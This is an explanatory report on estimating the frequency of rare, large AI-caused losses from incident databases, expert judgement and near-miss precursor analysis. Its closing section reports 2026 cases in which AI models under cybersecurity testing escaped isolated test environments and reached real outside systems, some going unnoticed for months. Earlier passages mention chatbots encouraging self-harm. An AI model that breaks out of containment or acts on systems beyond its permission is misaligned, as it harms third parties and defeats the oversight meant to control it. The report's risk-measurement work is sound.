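# Estimating rare AI disasters from incident records and expert judgement

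## The quantity to estimate and the two kinds of evidence

AI risk estimation is the attempt to work out how often artificial intelligence (AI) systems will cause harm and how bad it will be. For small harms, this is similar to ordinary accident statistics. Privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud happen every day, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us* sorts 1,600 reported cases by cause, harm and severity.

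Very few recorded AI incidents involve enormous losses, yet lawmakers ask about enormous losses. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess the risk of events that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law largely leaves the method open, as do the European Union's rules. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what a good method would be.

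Estimators can use two kinds of evidence. The first is the record of incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused or contributed to actual harm. The second is the judgement of people who know the technology or the sectors that use it. Jackson and colleagues also list test results, such as benchmark scores. These can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but they are a poor measure of how often people will be harmed as a result. In one of the main current methods, experts use the scores to estimate the chance of harm.

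### How often, and above what size

To put a number on the likelihood of an AI disaster, we have to specify the size of the disaster and the period. We can then estimate a frequency, which is the expected number of events per year that cause a loss above a stated size. For example, a frequency of 0.01 per year for losses above $10 billion means one such loss per century on average. Dollars leave out harms that have no price. Loss could also be measured in deaths without changing the mathematics.

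We can answer a question in this form with either kind of evidence, which makes it very useful in practice. With an incident record, we count the events above the threshold and divide by the number of years covered. For expert judgement, *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013) notes that many bank employees know little statistics, but the few published studies found them comfortable with questions about how often a loss exceeds some level. They typically answered that a loss of a given amount or more should happen once every so many years.

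Nobody can count events above a line that no event has crossed, so analysts split the problem. They estimate how often losses pass a lower line, where some record exists, and then turn to severity: the size of the harm, given that an event has happened. Write u for the lower line, x for the higher one and X for the loss in a single event. Then

frequency above x = (frequency above u) × P(X > x, given that X > u).

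The two factors, the number of events and their size, can behave very differently. More use of AI should mean more events, but an event may become enormous for another reason, such as thousands of firms depending on the same system. Bank losses show how large the gap between number and size can be. In loss data that US regulators collected from banks in 2004, which Shevchenko and Peters reproduce, a single category held 0.4% of the events and 67% of the money lost. This category, which fell outside the standard business lines, covered losses from dealings with clients and from business practices. A model that fitted the typical loss well could have missed most of the money lost.

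In an invented example, the record for 3 exposure-years shows one loss of at least $100 million that an AI system materially caused. That loss was far below $10 billion, and the question is how often a loss will exceed $10 billion. An exposure-year is one year of AI use at the present level, so a year with half of today's use counts as half. If use rises by half every year, the whole of history adds up to only three exposure-years, since 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3. Use is also hard to measure, because data on deployment and use do not exist or are not public for most types of AI harm, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

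In the invented example, the raw rate of events above $100 million is 1/3, or 0.33 a year. Suppose one in a hundred of these events exceeds $10 billion (this figure is also invented, and nothing in the record supports it). The rate of events above $10 billion is then 0.33 × 0.01 = 0.0033 a year, or once in 300 years.

Doing this for every size of loss produces an exceedance curve, which plots the yearly frequency of larger losses against the size of loss. In the invented example, it passes through 0.33 at $100 million and 0.0033 at $10 billion. The curve never rises as losses grow, because every loss above $10 billion is also above $100 million. The tail is the far right end of the curve, which covers the rare, very large losses.

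### A year's losses as a random sum

Actuaries have a standard way of putting frequency and severity back together, the compound model. In a given year N events happen, with losses X₁, X₂ and so on, and the year's total loss is

Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N.

N is also random, and Z is zero when N is zero. A hypothetical year with two events, of $150 million and $400 million, has a Z of $550 million. To use the model, an analyst has a computer draw a value of N, draw that many losses, add them up, and repeat this many thousands of times. The share of simulated years in which Z exceeds $10 billion is the estimated chance of such a year.

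*The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2006) describes the version that banks commonly used, in which the losses all come from one distribution, independently of each other and of N. This assumption is convenient but doubtful for AI, because one flaw in a widely used model could cause a dozen losses in the same week.

When the tail is heavy, a catastrophic year nearly always results from one catastrophic event rather than many middling ones, so the sum in such a year tends to be close to its largest term. Banks relied on this to approximate the extreme values of Z from the severity of single losses. It also makes the frequency of single losses above $10 billion a sensible quantity to estimate.

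For N, the usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events when they strike independently at a steady average rate. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

P(N = k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

With the invented rate of λ = 0.33, a year has a 72% chance of no event, a 24% chance of one and a 4% chance of more. The Poisson distribution also justifies the multiplication above. If each event independently has the same chance of growing past $10 billion, the number that do also follows a Poisson distribution, with λ multiplied by that chance.

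### Why the record is not enough

The raw rate of 0.33 a year is very uncertain because it rests on a single event. The standard way to find which true rates could plausibly have produced the record is an "exact" 95% interval. It excludes any rate so low that the chance of at least one event would be below 2.5%, and any rate so high that the chance of one event or none would be below 2.5%. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives the limits for one observed event as 0.0253 and 5.5716 expected events. Dividing these by 3 exposure-years gives rates of about 0.008 and 1.9 a year, so such losses could come anywhere from about once in 120 years to nearly twice a year.

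That answer applies to losses above $100 million. The invented record has no losses above $10 billion, so we use the rule of three for those. If the true rate is λ a year, the chance of seeing no events in n years is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. The upper 95% limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a serious complication and might assume its risk was zero. Three exposure-years without a $10 billion loss still allow a rate of up to about 1 a year. Lowering the limit to once a century would take 300 exposure-years without such a loss.

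Using that limit as a cautious estimate would be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen for caution can backfire when used in a further prediction or decision, and recommends using all the available information instead. The limit is also less free of assumptions than it looks. It equals the limit obtained by treating every possible rate, however high, as equally plausible beforehand (Particle Data Group, *Statistics*, 2025), and hardly anyone thinks that about $10 billion losses.

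A short record can also mislead by chance. Shevchenko and Wüthrich imagine a bank facing a risk whose true rate is once in 100 years. The bank started collecting data two years ago, and the event occurred in that time. Its record implies a rate of once in two years, which is fifty times too high. The chance of this is only about 2%, but an industry with hundreds of banks and dozens of risks will contain many such cases. Ignoring the event would also be wrong, as they say, and the bank cannot determine from its own data alone how much weight to give it.

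Estimates of rare losses improve very slowly as data accumulates. Shevchenko and Peters calculated how many losses a bank would need to record to estimate, from the data alone, the loss that only one in a thousand exceeds. For a lognormal distribution, a common choice for bank losses, 1,000 observations leave an error larger than the quantity itself. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 141,000. To estimate the total loss in a one-in-a-thousand year, a bank with ten losses a year would need roughly 100,000 years of records. AI developers cannot wait that long, and the systems they sell change every few months. A record of past losses does not show the effect of a safeguard or capability added last month, and public databases also miss some cases.

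### Why judgement is not enough

Experts can consider events that have never happened and so are missing from incident records. But nobody has had a chance to learn whether experts judge such events well.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was sceptical of expert intuition, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein admired it. In their joint article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that it deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Chess masters meet both conditions, but professionals who make long-term judgements often do not, because the feedback on their failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". An expert's confidence cannot substitute for these conditions because it is an unreliable sign of accuracy.

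Feedback on estimates of rare disasters is sparse, and it can also mislead. Suppose one expert estimates that a $10 billion loss happens once every 30 years on average, and another estimates once every 3,000 years. The chance of no such loss in the next ten years is 72% if the first expert is right and 99.7% if the second is. So the decade will probably pass without one, and both experts will feel somewhat vindicated.

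*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk. The 272 experts answered anonymously, saw each other's reasons and could revise their answers. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if mitigation stayed as it was. Catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A 10% chance in five years corresponds to a frequency of about 0.02 a year, or once in 47 years.

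If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The categories overlap, so the 85% figure is not a forecast anyone made, but it shows how little one can build on the individual estimates. Saeri and colleagues describe these estimates as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

The wording of a question can affect an estimate more than the respondent's knowledge does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) mentions an experiment in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it included example odds of other improbable events. The paper also reports substantial framing effects among the AI researchers surveyed for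 it.

In one study, people's accuracy on easier questions did not show whose judgement about disasters to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on forecasts the institute collected in 2022 from 169 people, some of them domain experts and the rest superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. By the time of the report, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Accuracy on those had almost no correlation with what a person believed about long-run catastrophic risk, so the optimists and the pessimists had similar track records.

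### Prior and posterior

Incident records and expert judgement can each help where the other is weak. Records are based on actual events, and experts can consider disasters that the records don't include. Experts also need the records, because they struggle to give informed judgements when they have no data to calibrate on, as Jackson and colleagues observe.

Bayesian statistics can combine the two kinds of evidence. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before seeing the data, and then uses the data to update it to a posterior, the distribution afterwards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach for AI, with expert judgement as the prior, updated with the limited data available.

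In an invented example, an expert thinks that losses above $100 million occur at a rate of either 0.1 or 1 a year and gives the two rates even odds. One event in 3 exposure-years has a probability of 22% at the lower rate and 15% at the higher, so the posterior odds are about 60 to 40 in favour of the lower. The record barely changes the expert's view, even though the two rates differ by a factor of ten. With so little data, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, so a careless prior will make it unreliable. Jackson and colleagues list combining incident records and expert judgement in a principled way among the unsolved problems in AI risk modelling.

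Banks have faced a similar estimation problem with operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The worst losses are rare and huge. In 1995, for example, a single rogue trader bankrupted Barings Bank. An international rulebook, Basel II, let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to set aside for this risk, under the Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA). The capital had to cover the total loss in all but one year in a thousand, a level far beyond any bank's experience. Basel II therefore required four kinds of evidence, which Shevchenko and Peters set out: the bank's own losses, relevant losses at other institutions, scenarios from experienced managers and risk experts, and indicators of the business environment and internal controls. An AI estimator has rough counterparts to all four, from incident records to the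 state of a developer's safeguards. Banking is a closer precedent than motor insurance, where claims are plentiful, or nuclear engineering, where engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a plant may fail. A bank's losses come from a shifting mixture of people, software and bad luck, which is much closer to the situation with AI. Regulators eventually abandoned the AMA, but banks first spent years trying to combine the four kinds of evidence into one number.

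## Turning AI incident records into counts and rates

Nobody keeps accounts of the harm AI causes, as a bank does for most of its operational losses, so estimators rely on public databases compiled mostly from newspaper reports. These databases hold thousands of entries, but estimating a frequency from them requires several corrections, some of which change the estimate more than another year of data would.

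### The public databases

People submit articles about AI failures to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors group articles about the same event under one number. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, reports that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, so the record depends heavily on what a small group of people reads. It also depends on what the editors look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported that the database gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1,618. A cluster of them came from Kosovo because Atherton, who edits the database, had searched Kosovan media for older cases. He warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm happens.

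The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that does the same job automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the monitor uses the most common label. Of the roughly 1,000 AI-related events it processes each day, it classifies about 30 as incidents or hazards.

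The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 entries at the start of December 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September. The December total was twelve times as many as the AIID had in the summer. Many of the OECD entries don't describe anything that has happened. One from 1 December is a warning by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that advanced AI could wipe up to $500 trillion off the value of the world's assets.

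The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID and uses a language model to rate their severity. In the first version, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), one request to the model summarised the incident and listed the harms. A second request rated the severity of those harms from the list alone, because commentary in the news reports had distorted the model's ratings. In the current version (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Incident Tracker*), the model rates 13 kinds of harm on five levels from negligible to catastrophic.

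These ratings are rough. In spot checks of the early version, Mylius found that about 20% of severity scores differed from a human's by one or two points. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the same 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint verdict at least that well, but 0.31 is a low standard. Because two people who read the same reports agreed so little on how bad the incidents were, a model's rating cannot replace an estimate of the loss in dollars.

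Few entries help with a question about $100 million losses. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, about half of the incidents have a deliberate cause, and the most common type of system is one for making deepfake videos. In an earlier version of the tracker, it found just one incident with more than negligible direct damage to the environment. Titles in the AIID's summer batch mention losses of about $2,000, $14,000 and nearly $1 million, and one links scam networks to $75 million in proceeds. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions an AI-aided scam that cost $25.6 million, about a quarter of the threshold in the invented example.

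### What companies must report

Companies know about failures that the press never reports, and a few laws require them to disclose some of these. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the laws as of May 2026. Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report them to the EU's AI Office. The start date of the high-risk duty has been under revision since late 2025. California's SB 53 applies to only a handful of frontier developers and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act is similarly narrow and does not take effect until January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI, although rules for particular sectors, such as California's for driverless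 cars, can also cover AI.

Outside estimators will see little of this information. Reports under the EU Act go to different authorities, which investigate them one by one, and nobody has to combine or publish them. California and New York do not require publication either. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, points out that only the most serious incidents meet the EU and California thresholds. The lack of publication is a bigger problem for estimating enormous losses than the high thresholds, which have little effect.

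### Deciding what counts as one event

Mengesha and colleagues ask analysts to specify the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the event to count and the timeframe before counting anything. Analysts can then ask how many such events happen per period among the subjects with that opportunity for harm. In the invented example, they could ask how many events in which an AI system materially causes a loss of at least $100 million happen per exposure-year among all organisations and people that AI systems can affect.

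Deciding where one event ends and the next begins is often the hard part. In September 2026 the OECD monitor listed a Taiwanese syndicate that had used AI voice-changing software in romance scams, taking more than NT$900 million (roughly $30 million) from over 20,000 victims. We could count this as one event or as one event per victim. We could also count all the syndicates that use the same software as a single event, and the total loss might then pass $100 million. Any of these choices can be reasonable, but the analyst has to use the same one for frequency and severity and explain it to any experts who estimate the same quantity.

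The databases also define their entries differently. The AIID accepts alleged harm and "near harm", while the OECD labels hazards separately. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, 5,312 of the OECD monitor's 14,530 entries were hazards. Hazards and near misses are useful for other purposes, but a count of incidents has to exclude them.

### Removing duplicates and composite entries

The OECD's software adds articles to an event for four days. Later articles, such as coverage of a lawsuit years after the harm, will probably become a separate entry. Even entries from the same day can overlap. On 1 December 2026 the OECD monitor had two entries that appear to describe the same breach of Canadian government networks. One of them also covered a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in the UK.

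Duplicates and composite stories can greatly inflate a count of incidents. In a case study on chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many conversations per year a US user sought support and the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories, three cases remained, with four people harmed.

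In the AIID, 12 entries matched for 2025, and a language model estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six were about individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were composites. Two of the composites accounted for nearly the whole total: a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot personas designed to promote harm. For 2024 there were two matching entries and two harms, so a chart of these totals would show harm growing at least 5,000-fold in a year because of those two composites.

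### Correcting for delay

Recent periods look safer than they were because some of their incidents have not been reported yet. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the reporting delay for driverless-car incidents averaged 170 days. Their fitted distribution implies that half of the reports arrive within about 17 days, 59% within a month and 88% within a year.

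Epidemiologists correct for reporting delays by nowcasting, which means dividing the recent count by the share of reports expected to have arrived by now. If the database shows ten incidents from a month ago, and 59% of reports are expected to arrive within a month, the corrected count is 10 / 0.59, or about 17.

The delay varies by type of harm. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day. Editors add further delay, depending on what they decide to research. In spring 2026, for example, the AIID added Croatian deepfakes from 2023 and 2024 after a search of Balkan media, as Atherton describes. News of a $100 million loss will usually come quickly, but it may take an investigation or a lawsuit to establish that AI caused it.

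### Estimating exposure

A rising incident count can mean that AI has become more dangerous per use, that people use it more, or that journalists write about it more. Booth reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose by 50% a year between 2022 and 2024. Atherton attributes this partly to greater media scrutiny. The OECD (2026) said in a conference talk that incidents were rising in number but were a stable share of AI-related news events.

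To separate danger from use, an analyst needs a measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues grade the evidence for exposure and harm in four tiers:

| Tier | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative source, such as vehicle crash filings |
| 2 | Several partial sources, which the analyst combines |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | No estimate, because experts cannot agree or their range spans more than two orders of magnitude |

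The result has the same confidence level as the weaker of the two estimates. Mengesha and colleagues regard abstaining as a finding, because policymakers learn from it that the evidence will not support even an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Analysts who followed this rule would often have to abstain on $10 billion losses. One expert may say such a loss happens once in 30 years and another once in 3,000, a difference of two orders of magnitude. Abstaining makes sense for someone tracking trends, where a wrong label does more harm than a missing one, but it doesn't help an insurer who has to set a price. A very wide probability distribution would express nearly the same ignorance, and the insurer could use it in calculations.

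The self-harm estimate is an example of tier 2. No source gives a count of the relevant conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues combined the number of weekly ChatGPT users, ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic and the share of its users who live in the US. They multiplied the result by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's data, they estimated that the default model responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025 and in 8% by the end of the year. This gave about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

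Harm rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. The researchers classify this trend as "mitigating", meaning that use is growing and harm per use is falling. When they simulated the uncertainty in their inputs, the trend was mitigating in 58.6% of simulations, escalating in 9.8% and unclear in 31.6%. The decimals mean little, since nearly everything in the calculation comes from one company's figures about its own product, extended to its competitors.

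Figures from the same sources show how to convert calendar years into exposure-years. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. If growth was steady between those dates, average use was 26% of the December 2025 level in 2024 and 68% in 2025. Counting a year of use at the December 2025 level as one exposure-year, the two calendar years together make about 0.94 exposure-years.

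Weekly users are a poor measure of exposure to very large losses. An AI agent with access to a payment system has more opportunity to lose $100 million than a great many people asking a chatbot for recipes. If companies have adopted such agents faster than the public has adopted chatbots, past exposure to such losses was even lower than the weekly user figures suggest. The measures for some harms are weaker still. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues counted the stars that eight open-source tools had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every two years. This probably tracks programmers' interest better than use.

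### Estimating the share recorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an incident has to pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and disclose it. The people who maintain the database then have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. Losses compound across the filters, so if each of the six let through 90% of the incidents that reached it, only 53% of all incidents would enter the database.

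The share of events that the database includes can be estimated by comparing it with a more complete record, where one exists, or by capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between two lists. Suppose one list has 40 events, another has 30, and 20 are on both. The second list includes half of the events on the first, so perhaps it includes half of all events, which would make the total about 60. This works only if the lists are independent. The AIID and the OECD monitor draw on many of the same news sources, so an event missing from one is likely to be missing from the other too, and the estimated total would be too low.

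All of this fits into one model. Let λ be the true rate per exposure-year, E the exposure and p the share of events that enter the record. We would expect λE events to happen. If each has the same chance p of entering the record, independently of the others, the recorded count N follows a Poisson distribution:

N ~ Poisson(p × E × λ)

The natural estimate of the event rate λ is N / (pE), where N is the number of recorded events, p is the probability that an event is recorded, and E is the exposure. Halving p and doubling λ leaves the expected count unchanged, so we cannot tell from the record alone whether events are rare or rarely recorded. Estimating p requires information from outside the record.

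In the invented example, suppose that only half of all such events enter the record. The 3 exposure-years then count as 1.5, and the estimated rate above $100 million doubles from 0.33 to 0.67 a year. Both ends of the 95% interval also double, to about 0.017 and 3.7 a year.

If the share of incidents recorded could be anything from a quarter to one, the estimate could be anything from 0.33 to 1.33, a factor of four. Chance alone gives a much wider interval, whose upper end is 220 times its lower end, so a better estimate of the share adds little precision for very rare losses. It can matter more than anything else for common harms, because chance causes less relative error when the count is large. Abraham and colleagues had 296 deepfake incidents, for which the standard error from chance would be about 6% under a Poisson distribution.

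The Poisson assumption is doubtful. Abraham and colleagues found a variance 12 to 14 times the mean in both of their case studies, whereas a Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean. Standard errors should therefore be about three and a half times as large as the Poisson model implies. The researchers switched to the negative binomial distribution, which allows the variance to exceed the mean. Some of the excess variance may come from real clustering of incidents, and some from journalists and editors, who tend to cover similar stories in bursts.

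### A check against driverless cars

California requires companies that test driverless cars on its public roads to report collisions within ten days and their total mileage every year. This is a rare chance to check a news-based record against a mandatory one. Abraham and colleagues compared 75 driverless-car incidents from the AIID, dating from July 2014 to February 2025, with California's collision reports from January 2019 onwards.

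The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12). Shifting one of them by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.20, so late reporting does not explain the mismatch.

The researchers then used fixed rules to assign each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", separately for each series. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

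κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 would mean no agreement beyond chance. An algorithm that detects abrupt changes did little better, finding three changes in the database and five in the California reports, of which only two coincided.

The mileage data also allowed the researchers to calculate incidents per million miles. This rate declined between December 2020 and November 2024, while the number of recorded incidents stayed flat. The decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

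This is a problem for anyone who uses the database to measure trends, but it matters less for very large losses. Many of the collisions that companies must report are presumably too minor for a newspaper, and the database included Tesla crashes and incidents outside California that the state's reports would not cover. A driverless-car accident that cost $100 million would very probably appear in both.

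Experts who read the database entries found some of what the statistics had missed. They left out Tesla, whose cars had human supervisors, and focused on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven. They then used the entries to work out when deployment had changed: Waymo's first California incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 that marked its expansion, and the October 2023 accident after which Cruise left the market. They say this sequence shows two of the shifts that matter most for policy.

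The evidence for expert reading is weak. The readers appear to have been the researchers themselves rather than an independent panel, so hindsight may have helped them. They identified changes in deployment, not in the danger per mile. Still, this is a sensible way to use experts, because they can know that Tesla does not belong in the count, or that a company has just put hundreds of cars on the road, without being good at forecasting.

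### Large losses and disputed causes

A loss of $100 million is hard to hide from shareholders, insurers and courts. Mengesha and colleagues judge that databases are most likely to record incidents that are acute and dramatic, happen in regulated sectors and harm victims with the resources to complain, and least likely to record slow, diffuse harms. The share of losses recorded should therefore rise with their size. In the invented example, even if the record misses half of the losses above $100 million, it would be unlikely to miss one above $10 billion. For losses of that size, the 3 exposure-years still count in full, and the upper limit from the rule of three stays at about 1 a year.

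Estimating frequency and severity separately can go wrong when the record misses a larger share of small losses than of large ones. Suppose losses above $100 million truly occur once a year, and one in a hundred of them exceeds $10 billion. The record includes every loss above $10 billion but only half of the others, so it shows about 0.5 losses a year, of which about one in fifty exceeds $10 billion. Multiplying the two gives 0.01 losses above $10 billion a year, which is correct. But an analyst who corrects the frequency to 1 a year and still uses one in fifty will get 0.02, twice the true rate. The analyst has to correct the distribution of loss sizes as well as the number of losses. Loss data that companies share usually leave out everything below a reporting threshold, which causes a related problem.

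Attributing harm to AI is harder, even for large incidents. The AIID describes Amazon's coding tool Kiro as "reportedly implicated" in a 13-hour outage of a cloud service in mainland China, and a large share of its titles contain similar hedges. Another entry concerns Google's earthquake alert system, which reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake itself caused the damage, so the system's contribution is the harm that timely warnings would have prevented, which cannot be observed.

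Evidence that AI was used to cause deliberate harm may never surface, because attackers do not announce which tools they used. Mengesha and colleagues had to leave cyberattacks unclassified, and Booth notes that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. A $10 billion cyberattack would be widely reported but could still be missing from every list of AI incidents. When a company is involved, it may also have a financial interest in whether the AI is blamed. A developer facing a lawsuit has reason to blame the customer's controls, and the customer has reason to blame the model.

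An analyst can deal with this by listing all large losses in which AI may have played a part, giving each a probability of meeting the definition, and running the calculation with both a strict and a generous count. The invented example has one recorded loss, which gives an estimate of 0.33 a year. If investigators later conclude that AI did not materially cause that loss, the count falls to zero and the analyst can give only an upper limit of about 1 a year. If they find that AI also caused a second loss, previously attributed to human error, the estimate doubles to 0.67 a year.

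## Using near misses to inform the rate of disasters

Near misses, events that could have led to serious harm but did not, are more common than disasters, so they give an estimator more to count than the single loss in the invented example. Precursor analysis uses them to estimate the rate of disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pioneered it in 1979 and still uses it.

### How the NRC does it

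For the NRC, the disaster is severe damage to a reactor's core. In 1978 a review committee urged the agency to analyse events that might be the first steps towards such an accident. In March 1979 about a third of a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the NRC started its programme that summer (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

The law requires nuclear plants to report every failure or degradation of a safety function. Reviewers screen out about 85% of these reports, and analysts compare the rest with a model of the plant. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) distinguishes two cases. If something disrupted the plant's operation, such as a loss of outside power, the analysts calculate the probability that core damage would follow. If safety equipment was out of order while the plant ran normally, they calculate how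 much this raised the probability of core damage while the fault lasted.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts an event as a precursor if it carried at least a one in a million probability of core damage, although the threshold can be higher for events that disrupt the plant's operation. The NRC calls a precursor important if that probability was at least one in 10,000, and significant if it was at least one in 1,000. The most recent significant precursor on the 2024 list is from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a damaged reactor lid and other faults. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 0.6%.

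Cooke, Ross and Stern (2011), in *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, reproduce an early calculation. At the Dresden 1 reactor in Illinois, the automatic shutdown failed to respond to a low water level. This would have been dangerous during a certain kind of interruption to the water supply, which analysts expected 0.56 times a year. The fault lasted 360 hours, so the chance of such an interruption in that time was 0.56 × 360/8,760 = 0.023. Core damage would then follow if the operators missed the low level (probability 0.005), or if they noticed it but the emergency cooling failed (0.995 × 0.005). The result is

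0.023 × (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005) = 0.00023,

or about 1 in 4,400. The shutdown failure has a probability of 1 in this calculation because it really happened. The other safeguards keep their ordinary chance of failing.

To get a rate, analysts add up these probabilities over a period and divide by the number of reactor-years. Sattison reports that the programme found 169 precursors for 1969–1979 and estimated 0.0023 core-damage accidents per reactor-year, or about one every 430 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980–1981 was 14 times lower. The analysts attributed the drop to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures.

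According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and the programme identified ten precursors. It identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total in its history. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk, so the estimate of that total is badly wrong if the analysts misjudged those two.

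### The probability that matters most

In the invented example, suppose one exposure-year contains 8 near misses and a disaster means a loss of at least $100 million. If each near miss had a 2% chance of becoming a disaster, the expected rate is 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 disasters a year, or about one every six years. If the chance was 0.2%, the rate is 0.016 a year, or about one every 60 years. The number of near misses is the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the judgement of how likely each one was to have become a disaster.

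Using near misses reduces the error from chance. The exact 95% interval for 8 observed events runs from about 3.5 to 15.8, so the upper end is less than five times the lower, compared with 220 times for a single event. Even if an expert cannot say whether the probability that a near miss becomes a disaster is 2% or 0.2%, the combined range is narrower than the one from the loss record alone. But the narrower range is an improvement only if the true probability lies between those two figures, and the near misses cannot guarantee that it does.

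Nuclear engineers can check their judgement against operating data. Cooke and colleagues explain that several hundred reactor-years of operation provided enough data to estimate the failure rates of most safety systems. The reactors were also similar enough to share a few standard models. Cooke and colleagues thought the method was promising for offshore drilling, but warned that the facilities were numerous and diverse and that few operators used quantitative risk methods. Both problems are at least as bad for AI.

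An average of 2% also seems high compared with the nuclear figures. No event on the NRC's list since mid-1985 has exceeded 1%. AI safeguards may be much weaker than a reactor's, but an expert who assigns 2% to every alarming incident is claiming that each was at least twice as dangerous as the worst American reactor event in four decades.

### The test intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, began disclosing cases in which models had acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 test runs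 and found three incidents, involving six runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

The delays before detection varied widely. AISI noticed its case within three days. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents dated from April, so it took about three months to find. The fourth took about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything.

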